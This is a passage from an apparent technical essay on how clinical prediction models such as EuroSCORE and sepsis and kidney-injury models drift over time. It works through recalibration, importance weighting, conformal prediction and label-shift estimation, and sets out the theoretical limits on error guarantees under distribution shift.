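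Some of the apparent rise in risk may have come from record-keeping. Van Calster and colleagues point out that putting a model into use can improve the measurement of its inputs. If staff began to record more of their patients' existing illnesses, scores would have risen even if the patients were no sicker. But more complete records do not prevent deaths. Among comparable patients, the risk of death fell by about a third (from 4.1% to 2.8%) if the whole rise in predicted risk came from recording, and by about half if the whole rise was real. The actual reduction is probably between the two, since the increase in average age is hard to attribute to record-keeping.

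Surgeons may also have become better at choosing patients who were fit in ways the model's inputs do not capture. This would lower the risk among patients with the same features, just as better treatment would. Earlier discharge could also have lowered the recorded death rate, because a patient who dies at home does not count as a hospital death. Counting all deaths within a fixed period after surgery would test this.

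The miscalibration affects audits as well as individual patients, because auditors compare each hospital's deaths with the number the model predicts. When deaths nationally are 37% of the predicted number, a hospital whose patients die at twice the national rate for their level of risk has 74% of its predicted deaths, so it would appear to be doing better than expected.

### A new intercept or new coefficients

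Risk can fall uniformly or by an amount that depends on particular features, and the two cases need different corrections to the model. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 6% but only 3% of patients die. If all patients had the same risk, their predicted odds of death would have to be multiplied by 0.48, from 6/94 to 3/97. Subtracting 0.72 from the intercept, the constant term in the regression, would do this.

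Now suppose patients differ in one feature, whether the heart pumps poorly, and the model is:

log odds of death = −3.66 + 2.28 × (1 if the heart pumps poorly, 0 if it pumps well)

The model predicts a 2.5% risk of death for the 80% of patients with good heart function and a 20% risk for the rest, which gives the 6% average. The death rate could fall to 3% because every patient's odds of death fell by the same factor, or because a new treatment helped only the patients with poor heart function.

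| | Old model | Uniform fall | Fall only with poor heart function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with good heart function | 2.5% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Risk with poor heart function | 20% | 10.3% | 5% |
| Average risk | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Correct intercept | −3.66 | −4.44 | −3.66 |
| Correct coefficient | 2.28 | 2.28 | 0.72 |
| AUROC of the old model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

A new intercept fully corrects the model after a uniform fall. If only the patients with poor heart function benefited, a new intercept would still make the average correct, but the model would predict a risk of 10.3% for those patients, whose true risk is 5%, and 1.2% for the others, whose true risk is 2.5%. In that case, the coefficient for heart function has to be re-estimated.

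EuroSCORE's stable AUROC suggests that much of the fall in risk was shared, although changes in several coefficients can also offset one another.

A uniform fall in death rates looks like label shift, which can be corrected using only the old and new outcome rates. For the EuroSCORE patients, correcting with those rates (4.1% and 2.8%) would multiply everyone's predicted odds of death by 0.67. If only the patients had changed, the expected death rate would be 5.6%. The correction lowers this to nearly 4%, still well above the actual 2.8%, because it ignores the increase in the patients' recorded risk. Refitting the intercept to each patient's prediction and outcome accounts for that increase.

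### What changed in the refitted models

Hickey's group also estimated the changes in P(Y|X) directly by refitting the model. In *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2013), they compared four approaches on the same registry: leaving a model alone, refitting it periodically, refitting it on a moving window of recent data, and updating it continuously. According to slides from a conference talk, *Dynamic clinical prediction models for cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2013), the continuous method updates the model every month. It treats each coefficient as last month's value plus a small change estimated from the new records.

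The intercept fell steadily, so risk was falling even after adjustment for the recorded features, which is stronger evidence of concept shift than the averages. The effects of some features, such as the urgency of the operation, stayed fairly stable. Others, such as heart function and surgery on the aorta in the chest, came to carry less risk than in the model that was not updated. Hickey and colleagues conclude from the EuroSCORE case that periodic refitting or a dynamic model is necessary.

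Coefficients can change without doing much damage to a model's overall calibration. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive-care patients in Silesia from 2010 to 2020, tested 37 associations between features and death after adjusting for other features. Fifteen differed significantly between the earlier and later years. Yet when the researchers tested a fitted model on a later period, it still ranked patients well, and its main fault was an intercept that no longer fitted. The researchers call this "level drift", as opposed to "structural drift", in which the coefficients must be re-estimated. They explain that the separate changes partly cancelled each other out. The model may still be less reliable for a patient whose main risk factor is one of those that changed.

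Logistic recalibration is an intermediate repair that estimates a new intercept and multiplies all the old coefficients by one common factor. Analysts judge the need for it by the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. In a simulation that changed the patients, the event rate and one feature's effect together, *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* found that a new intercept alone left typical slopes of about 0.75. Logistic recalibration brought them to between 0.95 and 1.0, though with more variation between runs. It would repair the model completely in the heart-function example, because that model has only one coefficient, but in a model with many features it cannot lower one feature's effect without changing the others.

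Full re-estimation requires data on many deaths, and few patients now die after heart surgery. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* reports a death rate of 1.8% in England and Wales between April 2015 and March 2018, with a median of 2,361 operations per hospital. That is about 42 deaths in three years at a typical hospital. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that even validating a model takes at least 100 to 200 deaths. A single hospital would struggle to re-estimate EuroSCORE reliably, so it makes sense to use national data. The audit used a recalibrated logistic EuroSCORE.

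### The replacement drifted too

A new model, EuroSCORE II, appeared in 2012, but the problem continued. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023) found that it consistently overestimated the risk of all types of major heart surgery in the Netherlands, although its discrimination was again good.

By contrast, deaths exceeded predictions at a Latin American hospital 2,600 metres above sea level, where 6.1% of coronary bypass patients died, compared with a predicted 2.9%, according to *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk*. For surgery on the aorta in the chest, deaths were 4.67 times the predicted number, but there were only ten deaths, and the evidence that the error differed between operations was weak.

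No single new intercept could correct the model in both places. The difference between the two countries also weakens the idea that surgical risk falls everywhere with time, although the comparison cannot show whether the patients, the care or the records are responsible. A 2026 review, *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, says that researchers have recently developed a EuroSCORE 3 to recalibrate predictions for current patients. Its developers will have newer data, but like those who worked with the 1995 records, they cannot guarantee anything about future patients without a limit on how far P(Y|X) can move, and they cannot get that limit from past records alone.

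### Event rates, patients and associations in kidney-injury models

EuroSCORE is a single regression, so we cannot tell from its history whether another kind of model would have stayed accurate for longer. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compared seven regression and machine-learning methods on national records from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. One set of models predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during a hospital stay. Davis trained these models on 2003 admissions and tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years.

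The AUROC stayed at around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated risk. The rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, while patients became older and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer. As in heart surgery, those changes would normally mean more cases. This suggests concept shift, although less strongly than for EuroSCORE, because the use of various medications also changed and could have lowered the expected risk.

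Davis considered three kinds of change separately and compared each with the models' errors over time:

| What changed | What happened to the models |
|---|---|
| Event rate | All the models overpredicted more as the rate fell |
| Association between features and outcome | The kidney-injury models' calibration began to differ from one method to another |
| Patient mix | In models of death within 30 days, some methods lost less calibration than others |

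The first two rows are consistent with each other. Each method had fitted the same average risk, so a general fall in risk would affect them all similarly. A change in one feature's effect would do more harm to the methods that relied most on that feature.

The evidence on patient mix comes from the second set of models, which predicted death within 30 days of admission. In *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) used "membership models" to measure how the patient mix changed. Like the classifier in the readmission example, these models try to distinguish later patients from development patients.

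Random forests and neural networks were less sensitive to changes in patient mix than most of the regressions, perhaps partly because flexible models estimate risk more accurately for patients who were rare in the development data. But flexibility cannot be the whole reason, because a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which only shrinks the coefficients towards zero, drifted about as little as the random forest.

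Separating the shifts is useful, but it doesn't measure how much each one contributed to the errors. Event rates, patients and associations all changed over the same years, and Davis reports that these changes correlated or coincided with the errors. The change in event rate is a prevalence change, not a separate cause.

### When an alert prevents the outcome it predicted

Surgery and hospital care improved for reasons mostly unrelated to the models. A successful model can also change P(Y|X). Van Calster and colleagues explain that if a prediction leads doctors to give a treatment that prevents the outcome, nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment.

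Let r(x) be the risk for patients with features x if there were no alert. Let a(x) be the share of them for whom staff act on an alert, and e(x) the share of their outcomes that this action prevents. The risk that appears in the records is then:

recorded risk = r(x) × [1 − a(x) × e(x)]

Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk for 100 patients and a 2% risk for another 900. It raises an alert for the first group, staff always respond, and treatment prevents half the outcomes in that group.

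| | Before the alerts | With the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes among the 100 high-risk patients | 40 | 20 |
| Outcomes among the other 900 | 18 | 18 |
| Precision of the alert | 40% | 20% |
| AUROC of the model | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The model now performs worse on every measure in the table, yet its use has prevented 20 outcomes, and the 40% risk it predicted was correct for patients who receive no extra treatment. The change in the records is concept shift, but the risk fell only for patients who set off an alert. A new intercept would therefore wrongly lower the predictions for the other 900 patients as well.

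Refitting the whole model is more dangerous. A model trained on the new records would correctly estimate a 20% risk for patients with these features when staff give them extra treatment. If the hospital issues alerts only above 30%, these patients would no longer trigger them. Staff might then stop the extra treatment, and the risk would return to 40%. Refitting was the right response to better care for EuroSCORE because that care did not depend on the model's alerts.

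### The intensive-care simulation

In 2023 Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this process with records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions. The records came from Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to *How Does Predictive AI Impact Healthcare*. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results of three scenarios.

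| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it on the new records | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining |
| A hospital uses a kidney-injury model, then builds a mortality model | The mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

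A loss of specificity means more false alarms. If a model's specificity fell by 39%, from 80% to about 49%, it would wrongly flag about half of the patients without the outcome instead of a fifth. The loss probably occurs because the new records contain patients who looked very ill but survived because of the first model, so signs of severe illness no longer separate deaths from survivals as clearly.

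The second scenario may be the most awkward for hospitals, because a hospital that checked each model separately could miss it. The mortality model's developers did nothing wrong, and no earlier mortality model had influenced care. But their training records already reflected another model's alerts, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths.

These losses come from a simulation, which has to assume how staff respond and how well treatment works. Those assumptions matter because a(x) and e(x) in the formula above determine how far the recorded risk falls. If doctors ignore most alerts, or if the treatment does little, the records will hardly change. The study therefore shows that the effect can be large, but it doesn't measure the effect in any working hospital.

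Sepsis rates stayed steady at the four health systems that launched Epic's updated model. This is some evidence from real use, but it is a weak test of the mechanism. Preventing a fifth of the outcomes among a small group of flagged patients might barely change the total. Alerts could also lead doctors to record more sepsis, which would hide a real reduction.

In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track which patients a model's predictions have affected. These records would supply a(x) but not e(x), because doctors may act on alerts mainly for patients who already worry them. A hospital could estimate both the benefit and the untreated risk by withholding alerts for a random sample of patients and comparing their outcomes with those of similar patients whose alerts went through. This is easiest to justify before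 anyone knows whether the alerts help. Once a hospital has good evidence that they save lives, it can no longer justify withholding them just to keep its training data clean.

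## Guarantees for changed patients or changed outcome rates, applied to the cases

A certificate is a numerical bound on a model's error or coverage that analysts prove from data under stated assumptions. The simplest certificate assumes that development and target patients come from the same distribution. Suppose developers fix a model and then test it on m patients whom they did not use to build it. With probability at least 1 − δ:

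target error ≤ measured error + √[ln(1/δ) / (2m)]

This is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value. With 1,000 patients and δ = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for any model and any disease.

All seven cases violated the assumption of a single distribution, but in different ways. The heart-failure patients in the single-hospital readmission study had different diagnoses, so P(X) changed. Live records and new scanners altered the recorded features of similar patients, which changed P(X|Y). The pneumonia X-rays differed between hospitals in both P(Y) and P(X|Y). In the first months of COVID-19, P(X) changed and P(Y|X) probably did too. A new definition of sepsis changes what Y means, and P(Y|X) was lower after heart surgery improved. In each case, testing on more development patients would have shrunk the margin, but the bound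 still would not have applied to the target.

### Weighting the development patients

Under covariate shift, the development data still contain the right P(Y|X), so only the mix of patients needs correcting. Let d(x) and t(x) be the frequencies of features x in the development and target data, and let L(x,y) be the model's loss. Then:

1. target error = Σ t(x) × P(y|x) × L(x,y)
2. = Σ d(x) × [t(x)/d(x)] × P(y|x) × L(x,y)
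3. = the development average of w(x) × L(x,y), where w(x) = t(x)/d(x)

The sums run over all features and outcomes. The first line relies on the covariate-shift assumption because it uses the development hospital's P(y|x) to calculate the target's error. The second line divides by d(x), so every kind of target patient must also occur at the development hospital.

In the fever example, 20% of development patients have fever and 60% of patients at the covariate-shift hospital do. The weights are 60/20 = 3 for patients with fever and 40/80 = 0.5 for those without. A rule that flags every patient with fever is wrong for 70% of patients with fever and 5% of the rest, so its error in development is 18%. Its weighted error is 0.2 × 3 × 70% + 0.8 × 0.5 × 5% = 44%, which equals its error at the new hospital and can be calculated without outcome data from that hospital.

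With a finite sample, the weighted error is only an estimate. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved that for known weights and a fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ:

target error ≤ weighted error + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3m) + √[2 d₂ ln(1/δ)/m]

M is the largest weight and d₂ is the average squared weight in the development population. The guarantee assumes that the features determine the outcome completely, but the same argument works for uncertain outcomes if P(Y|X) is unchanged. In the fever example, M is 3 and d₂ is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 2. With 1,000 patients and δ = 5%, the margin is 11.5 points, so the guaranteed upper limit on the rule's error is about 56%. With equal weights, the same formula would give a margin of 7.9 points.

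Another way to express this cost is the effective sample size, a rule of thumb that Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, take from earlier work:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Of the 1,000 development patients, 200 have a weight of 3 and 800 have a weight of 0.5. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 2,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,000 = 500, half the actual number of patients.

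The effective sample size can fall much further. Suppose that 60% of target patients belong to a group that makes up only 1% of 1,000 development patients. The 10 development patients in that group then have a weight of 60, the other 990 have a weight of about 0.4, and the effective sample size is 28. Cortes and colleagues also show that for a normally distributed feature, the weights have a finite variance only if the feature's standard deviation among development patients is more than about 71% of that among target patients. Data from a hospital with a narrow range of patients therefore provide little information about a hospital with a wide range, even if both have the same average patient.

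### Prediction intervals with the same weights

A bound on average error does not tell a doctor how far to trust one prediction. Conformal prediction instead puts an interval around each prediction and guarantees how often such intervals contain the true value. Tibshirani and colleagues extended it to covariate shift. The faster version of their method has five steps, shown here for a model that predicts length of stay:

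1. Train the model on part of the development data.
2. For each patient in the rest, the calibration set, record the absolute difference between the predicted and actual stay.
3. Give every calibration patient, and the new patient, the weight w(x). Divide the weights by their total so that they sum to 1.
4. Treat the new patient's error as infinite, since nobody knows it yet. Find the smallest error q such that patients with errors of q or less have at least 90% of the total weight.
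5. Report the predicted stay plus or minus q.

With equal weights, this is ordinary conformal prediction. If the new patient comes from the same distribution as the calibration patients, the new error is equally likely to have any rank, so it falls within the smallest 90% at least 90% of the time. Under covariate shift, the ranks are no longer equally likely, and the weights give their correct probabilities.

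Suppose the prediction is within one day for 96% of patients without fever and 70% of patients with it. An interval of plus or minus one day covers 91% of patients in the development data, but only 80% at a new hospital where 60% of patients have fever. If an interval of plus or minus three days covers 99% of patients without fever and 86% of patients with it, using that interval at the new hospital brings coverage back to 91%.

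The guarantee holds on average over patients, and in this example the interval still misses 14% of those with fever. Tibshirani and colleagues explain that earlier work proved that any method guaranteeing 90% coverage for every possible set of features, for all distributions, must generally produce intervals of infinite expected length.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with five features and a shift they created. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. This confirms that the method works when the shift really is covariate shift and there are few features, which is an easier setting than most hospital records.

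### Estimated weights and missing patients

A hospital does not know the true weights, but it can estimate them with the kind of classifier described in the readmission section. If the classifier gives a patient a probability p of coming from the target, the weight is p/(1 − p), apart from a constant that cancels when the weights are normalised. In the fever example, with equal numbers of patients from each hospital, p is 3/4 for patients with fever and 1/3 for the rest, so the weights are again 3 and 0.5.

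Estimating the ratio weakens the guarantee. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that correct coverage requires both the covariate-shift assumption and a ratio that is known or well approximated. The ratio is easy to approximate for one yes-or-no feature, such as fever. A sample of 100 target patients would usually put the share with fever between 50% and 70%, and the weight between 2.5 and 3.5. Nobody could check the estimated weights this way for the 8,070 features of the Michigan infection model.

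The estimate becomes unreliable when the two groups barely overlap. In about 2% of the cases in the wing-noise experiment, one type of classifier gave a measurement a 100% probability of coming from the target, which implies an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 1% and 99% to avoid this. This keeps the calculation stable, but it cannot provide outcomes for patients the development hospital never saw.

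Conformal prediction at least makes a severe shortage visible. If 1,000 calibration patients have a total weight of 1,000, a new patient with a weight above about 111 has more than 10% of the combined weight, so the 90% interval for that patient is infinite. If the hospital has capped the weights, however, it will get a finite interval with no coverage guarantee.

### Estimating a new outcome rate

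Label shift needs far fewer weights, because they depend on the outcome rather than the features. A yes-or-no outcome needs only two. The weight for patients with the outcome is its new rate divided by its old rate, and the weight for patients without it is the new share of such patients divided by the old share. But a hospital that has not recorded any outcomes does not know the new rate.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate it from the model's confusion matrix, a table of how often each prediction goes with each outcome. Under label shift, a fixed model's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same. If π is the new outcome rate:

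share flagged = sensitivity × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)

π = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Flagging every patient with fever has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 15.6%. If 24.4% of patients at a new hospital have fever, the estimated prevalence π is (24.4 − 15.6)/(60 − 15.6), or about 20%. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that a 1966 epidemiology paper had anticipated their estimator.

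The method requires that P(X|Y) is unchanged, that every outcome in the target also occurs in development, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. For two outcomes, the matrix is invertible exactly when the sensitivity and the false-positive rate differ, even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated.

A small difference between the sensitivity and the false-positive rate still makes the estimated outcome rate imprecise, because the formula divides by that difference. With 500 target patients, sampling error in the share with fever is about plus or minus 3.8 points, which becomes plus or minus 8.5 points in the estimated outcome rate. If the sensitivity and the false-positive rate differed by only 10 points, the same sampling error would become plus or minus 38 points.

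Lipton and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of the estimated weights, but it requires a lot of data when the outcome is rare or the model is weak. The bound applies only if the number of development patients n is greater than 80 ln(n)/σ², where σ measures how close the confusion matrix is to being non-invertible. For the fever rule, σ is about 0.05, so the bound would require roughly 380,000 patients. The estimate is usable with far fewer, but a hospital of ordinary size would have to rely on an ordinary sampling calculation instead of the bound.

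### Prediction sets under label shift

*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses these outcome weights in conformal prediction. For a diagnosis, the method gives a set of possible answers instead of an interval. Much as before, it tries each possible answer for the new patient and keeps those that are not too unusual compared with the weighted calibration patients. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats the covariate-shift and label-shift versions as instances of one weighted method.

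If the new outcome rates are known exactly, the sets have their stated coverage at any sample size. If the rates are estimated, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove this coverage only as the sample size approaches infinity, under some technical conditions.

Their paper also describes an older method that needs only development data, with none from the target population. It calibrates each answer separately, so that the set includes "disease" for at least 90% of patients with the disease and "no disease" for at least 90% of patients without it. If both statements hold, coverage is at least 90% at any disease rate.

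The sets may be too large to use. If fever is the only feature and the coverage target is 90%, every patient's set must contain both answers. Leaving out "disease" for patients without fever would miss 40% of all patients with the disease, and leaving out "no disease" for patients with fever would miss 15.6% of all patients without it. Podkopaev and Ramdas acknowledge that such sets would be disappointing and suggest that calibrated probabilities may be more useful when there are only two outcomes.

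For those probabilities, they prove that the error at the target is at most 2κ times the error in development, plus a term for mistakes in the estimated weights, where κ is the larger outcome weight divided by the smaller. In the label-shift example the weights are 2 and 0.89, so κ is 2.25, which is also the factor by which everyone's odds of the outcome rise. With perfect weights, a calibration error of 2 points in development could therefore grow to at most 9 points at the target.

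### One fever rate, two guarantees

A hospital where 24.4% of patients have fever could apply either method. As the first section showed, covariate shift implies an outcome rate of 11.1% and label shift implies 20%. The risk for a patient with fever also differs, at 30% under covariate shift and 49.1% under label shift. Each certificate is valid under its own assumption, and collecting more features from the same kind of patient record may not reveal which assumption is true.

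Features can sometimes rule out label shift, because a single new outcome rate has to account for the change in every feature. If fever is the only feature, any share of feverish patients from 15.6% to 60% fits some outcome rate, but with many features there may be no rate that fits them all. Lipton and colleagues suggest a test of this kind. No equivalent test can rule out covariate shift, because an unchanged P(Y|X) is compatible with any new mix of the same kinds of patients.

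The choice between label shift and covariate shift therefore depends on knowledge from outside the features. Label shift becomes more plausible if regional laboratories report an outbreak, and covariate shift if the hospital has just begun to accept feverish patients from a neighbouring clinic. Lipton and colleagues warn that neither assumption holds when an unrecorded factor affects both the features and the outcome, which is common in clinical data.

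A small audit is often better than arguing about causes. Among 200 patients, the hospital should find about 22 outcomes under covariate shift and about 40 under label shift, so it could usually tell the two apart. An intermediate number would be evidence that both explanations are wrong.

Local outcomes also let a hospital return to the ordinary bound, which requires no assumption about the type of shift. With 200 randomly chosen target patients, Hoeffding's margin is 8.7 points. The weighted bound from 1,000 development patients had a margin of 11.5 points, which a little over 110 local patients would match. Where outcomes arrive quickly, as with 30-day readmission, a hospital probably has little reason to rely on weighting for long.

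### The two guarantees and the seven cases

Neither guarantee would have covered any of the failures if it had been computed from development data alone. With target features, a guarantee could plausibly have covered one of them. The table lists the two readmission models separately.

| Case | Covariate-shift guarantee | Label-shift guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, one hospital | Covered only with target data: requires the heart-failure patients' features | Not covered: diagnoses probably differed whatever the outcome |
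| Readmission, two hospitals | Not covered: the hospitals extracted emergency visits differently | Not covered, for the same reason |
| Infection risk on live data | Not covered: the same patients had different recorded features | Not covered: the features of uninfected patients changed |
| Eye scans and mammograms | Not covered: the new images may have no counterparts among the old ones | Not covered: P(X\|Y) changed |
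| Pneumonia on X-rays | Not covered: nearly every image reveals its hospital | Not covered: the AUROC fell by more than sampling error |
| Sepsis alerts and COVID-19 | Probably not covered: COVID-19 status was missing from the features | Not covered: viral sepsis probably looks different |
| New sepsis definition | Not covered: every weight is 1 | Not covered: the features of recorded cases changed |
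| Heart surgery | Not covered: risk fell among patients with the same features | Not covered: predicted risks rose while deaths fell |

In the single-hospital readmission case, the hospital could have weighted its general patients to resemble its heart failure patients before it knew whether any heart failure patients returned. If covariate shift explains most of the drop, the weighted accuracy would have been much closer to the actual 53% than to 70%. The evidence that covariate shift explains most of the drop, and therefore that the guarantee covers this case, is reasonable but not conclusive.

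Weighting fails for the pneumonia network because images from different hospitals are too easy to tell apart. The hospital classifier almost never misidentified images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, which implies weights close to zero for nearly all the development images and very large weights for a few. The cues that inflated the network's internal AUROC also remove the overlap that the guarantee requires.

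A method can also produce a definite estimate when its assumption is false. The mammography upgrade is an extreme example. In round numbers, suppose Mia flagged 90% of women with cancer and 10% of other women before the upgrade, and 30% of all women after it. The confusion-matrix formula would estimate the new cancer rate as (30 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 25%, when the screening service was finding cancer in fewer than 1% of women. Anyone who works in breast screening would reject that estimate.

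The errors for heart surgery would have been easier to believe for a hospital that knew its patients were getting older. Covariate shift alone implied about twice the actual death rate at the end of the period. Label-shift estimation would have adjusted the death rate in the wrong direction, upward, because the average predicted risk had risen.

### Weighting in clinical data

Gao, Mar and Chen (2021), in *More Generalizable Models For Sepsis Detection Under Covariate Shift*, tested weighting on intensive-care records. They trained three kinds of model to detect sepsis from six vital signs, using 1,431 patients with sepsis and 1,600 without. To create a covariate shift, they grouped patients by blood pressure, then trained on one group and tested on the other. They then retrained each model with weights from four estimation methods.

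In a separate experiment, they created a concept shift by keeping the test patients' features but replacing their outcomes with labels generated without using those features.

| AUROC | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both blood-pressure groups in training and testing | 0.790 | 0.820 | 0.802 |
| Covariate shift, no weights | 0.673 | 0.773 | 0.694 |
| Covariate shift, best of four weightings | 0.707 | 0.791 | 0.715 |
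| Concept shift, no weights | 0.394 | 0.381 | 0.393 |
| Concept shift, four weightings | 0.364–0.385 | 0.383–0.438 | 0.334–0.386 |

Under covariate shift, the best of four weighting methods recovered 19% to 38% of the lost AUROC. The gain is modest, and choosing the best method after seeing the test results makes it look larger. The two blood-pressure groups may have overlapped too little for weighting to recover more. Two of the four methods also worsened the neural network's Brier score, from 0.210 to about 0.235.

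Under concept shift, weighting did not restore the models' performance. The theory predicts this, because P(X) had not changed and the correct weight for every patient was 1. But the experiment was an easy demonstration, since no method could predict labels that are unrelated to the features. Such labels should also give an AUROC of about 0.5, and the reported values are well below that, perhaps through chance in a small test set or because the labels were not quite independent of the features. A more realistic test would change the risk for some patients and leave it the same for others, as an improvement in surgery might.

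Gao and colleagues also raised the share of patients with sepsis from 45.9% to 55.6%. The AUROC barely changed, and they conclude that the shift did not substantially affect performance. But label shift cannot change a fixed model's expected AUROC, as the pneumonia section showed, so we cannot tell from this result whether the predicted risks were still correct.

More recent clinical evidence is limited. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, the 2026 study of colorectal cancer recurrence, tested weighting on patients from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. The researchers weighted towards the average patient in a meta-analysis rather than towards a particular hospital. Calibration improved in most settings and discrimination hardly changed. The clearest improvement came when they pooled the external hospitals (p =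 0.037).

This is encouraging for developers who do not know where their model will be used, but it does not guarantee performance at any one hospital. The researchers had only summary statistics for the target, so they had to assume the covariances between features were the same everywhere. They also describe one set of weights as a correction for concept shift, but these weights are based on predicted risk and are the same for every patient in a risk group. The weights change the share of high-risk patients the model learns from but not how often patients in a given group relapse, so they cannot correct a real change in P(Y|X).

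The closest recent test for label shift is the test of the 2025 method for identifying shifts in medical images. That test created prevalence shifts by resampling, so P(X|Y) stayed the same by design.

Few developers seem to use any of these methods. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, searched the literature up to September 2023 for ways to build clinical prediction models that work in new populations. They included 18 of 1,761 articles, and four of the 18 used density-ratio weights like those described here. A convincing test of the certificates would be simple to design. Researchers would calculate the weighted bound for a new hospital from its patients' features, publish it, and then compare it with the outcomes once they are known.

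## What a guarantee can say when outcomes relate differently to features

Weighting by features requires an unchanged P(Y|X), and weighting by outcomes requires an unchanged P(X|Y). Better heart surgery, a new definition of sepsis and alerts that prevent the predicted outcome break both conditions. If P(Y|X) can change in any way, nobody can prove a useful bound on a model's error from development data, even with the features of every target patient. Proving one requires a limit on how far the risk can change, results from other hospitals, or outcomes from the target.

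### Two hospitals that look the same

Suppose a model has an error rate of e in development. Hospital A has the same features and outcomes as the development hospital. Hospital B has the same features, but every patient has the opposite outcome. The limit follows in three steps:

1. The model reads only the features, so it makes the same predictions at both hospitals. Every prediction that is right at A is wrong at B, so its error is e at A and 1 − e at B.
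2. An analyst who has the development data and the target's features, but no target outcomes, sees the same data in both cases. Any method therefore gives the same bound for both.
3. A bound that is valid at both hospitals must be at least e and at least 1 − e. One of these is at least one half.

Allowing the bound a 5% chance of failure doesn't help. A bound that holds with 95% probability at each hospital must still, with 95% probability, be at least the larger of e and 1 − e.

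In the fever example, flagging every patient with fever has an error of 18% in development, so an error bound that holds at both hospitals must be at least 82%. For a model with a development error of 1%, the bound must be at least 99%. Retraining on the target's features doesn't solve the problem, because any new rule's errors at A and B also add up to 100%.

A doctor would know that no real hospital resembles B, but that knowledge comes from outside the data, and smaller changes cause the same difficulty. In the concept-shift column of the first fever table, the features are the same as in development, but the outcome rate is 20% instead of 10%. The old model's average prediction is 10% in both cases. A calibration guarantee that covers both cases must allow the average prediction to be wrong by 10 percentage points.

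### The term that requires target outcomes

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, show where the missing information enters the calculation. Their simplest bound is:

target error ≤ development error + difference in features + difference in risks

The last term is the average absolute difference between the two hospitals' risks for patients with the same features. At hospital B, the risk is 70% with fever instead of 30%, and 95% without fever instead of 5%. The average difference is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 90 = 80 points, so the bound for the fever rule is 18% + 0 + 80% = 98%. The bound is valid, since the actual error is 82%, but calculating it requires outcomes from B.

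Their main bound measures the difference in features in a way that analysts can estimate from unlabelled patients. It replaces the difference in risks with a joint-error term:

λ = the smallest possible value of (a rule's development error + the same rule's target error)

The minimum is over all the rules the model could have learned. For hospital B, every rule's two errors add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the bound exceeds 100%.

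The bound can also be loose when nothing has changed. The best rule in the fever data predicts that nobody will have the outcome, and it is wrong for 10% of patients. It would also be wrong for 10% at an identical hospital, so λ, the sum of the two errors, is 20%. The bound for the fever rule is then 38%, although its error is still 18%. Ben-David and colleagues regard a small λ as the most relevant case. That seems reasonable for spam filters, one of their examples, but less so for clinical outcomes that the features predict poorly.

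A bound on classification error can also miss poor calibration. A rule predicting that every heart-surgery patient will survive was wrong for 4.1% of patients at the start of the EuroSCORE study and 2.8% at the end. Over the same decade, EuroSCORE came to predict nearly three times as many deaths as occurred.

### Why covariate shift alone is not enough

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a similar problem can arise even if P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a laboratory reports a value to many decimal places, and by chance every development patient's value ends in an odd digit and every target patient's in an even one. Any cut-off would put almost the same proportion of each group above it.

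P(Y|X) could be unchanged whether all of the target patients have the outcome or none do, because the development data contain no patient with an even last digit. Any rule's error rates in these two cases add up to 100%. Therefore, for any learning method and any number of development patients, the method has at least a 50% chance in one of the two cases of producing a rule that is wrong at least half the time.

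The two theorems show that covariate shift does not guarantee success when combined with only similar features or only a small λ. Similar features and a small λ together are sufficient, with or without covariate shift.

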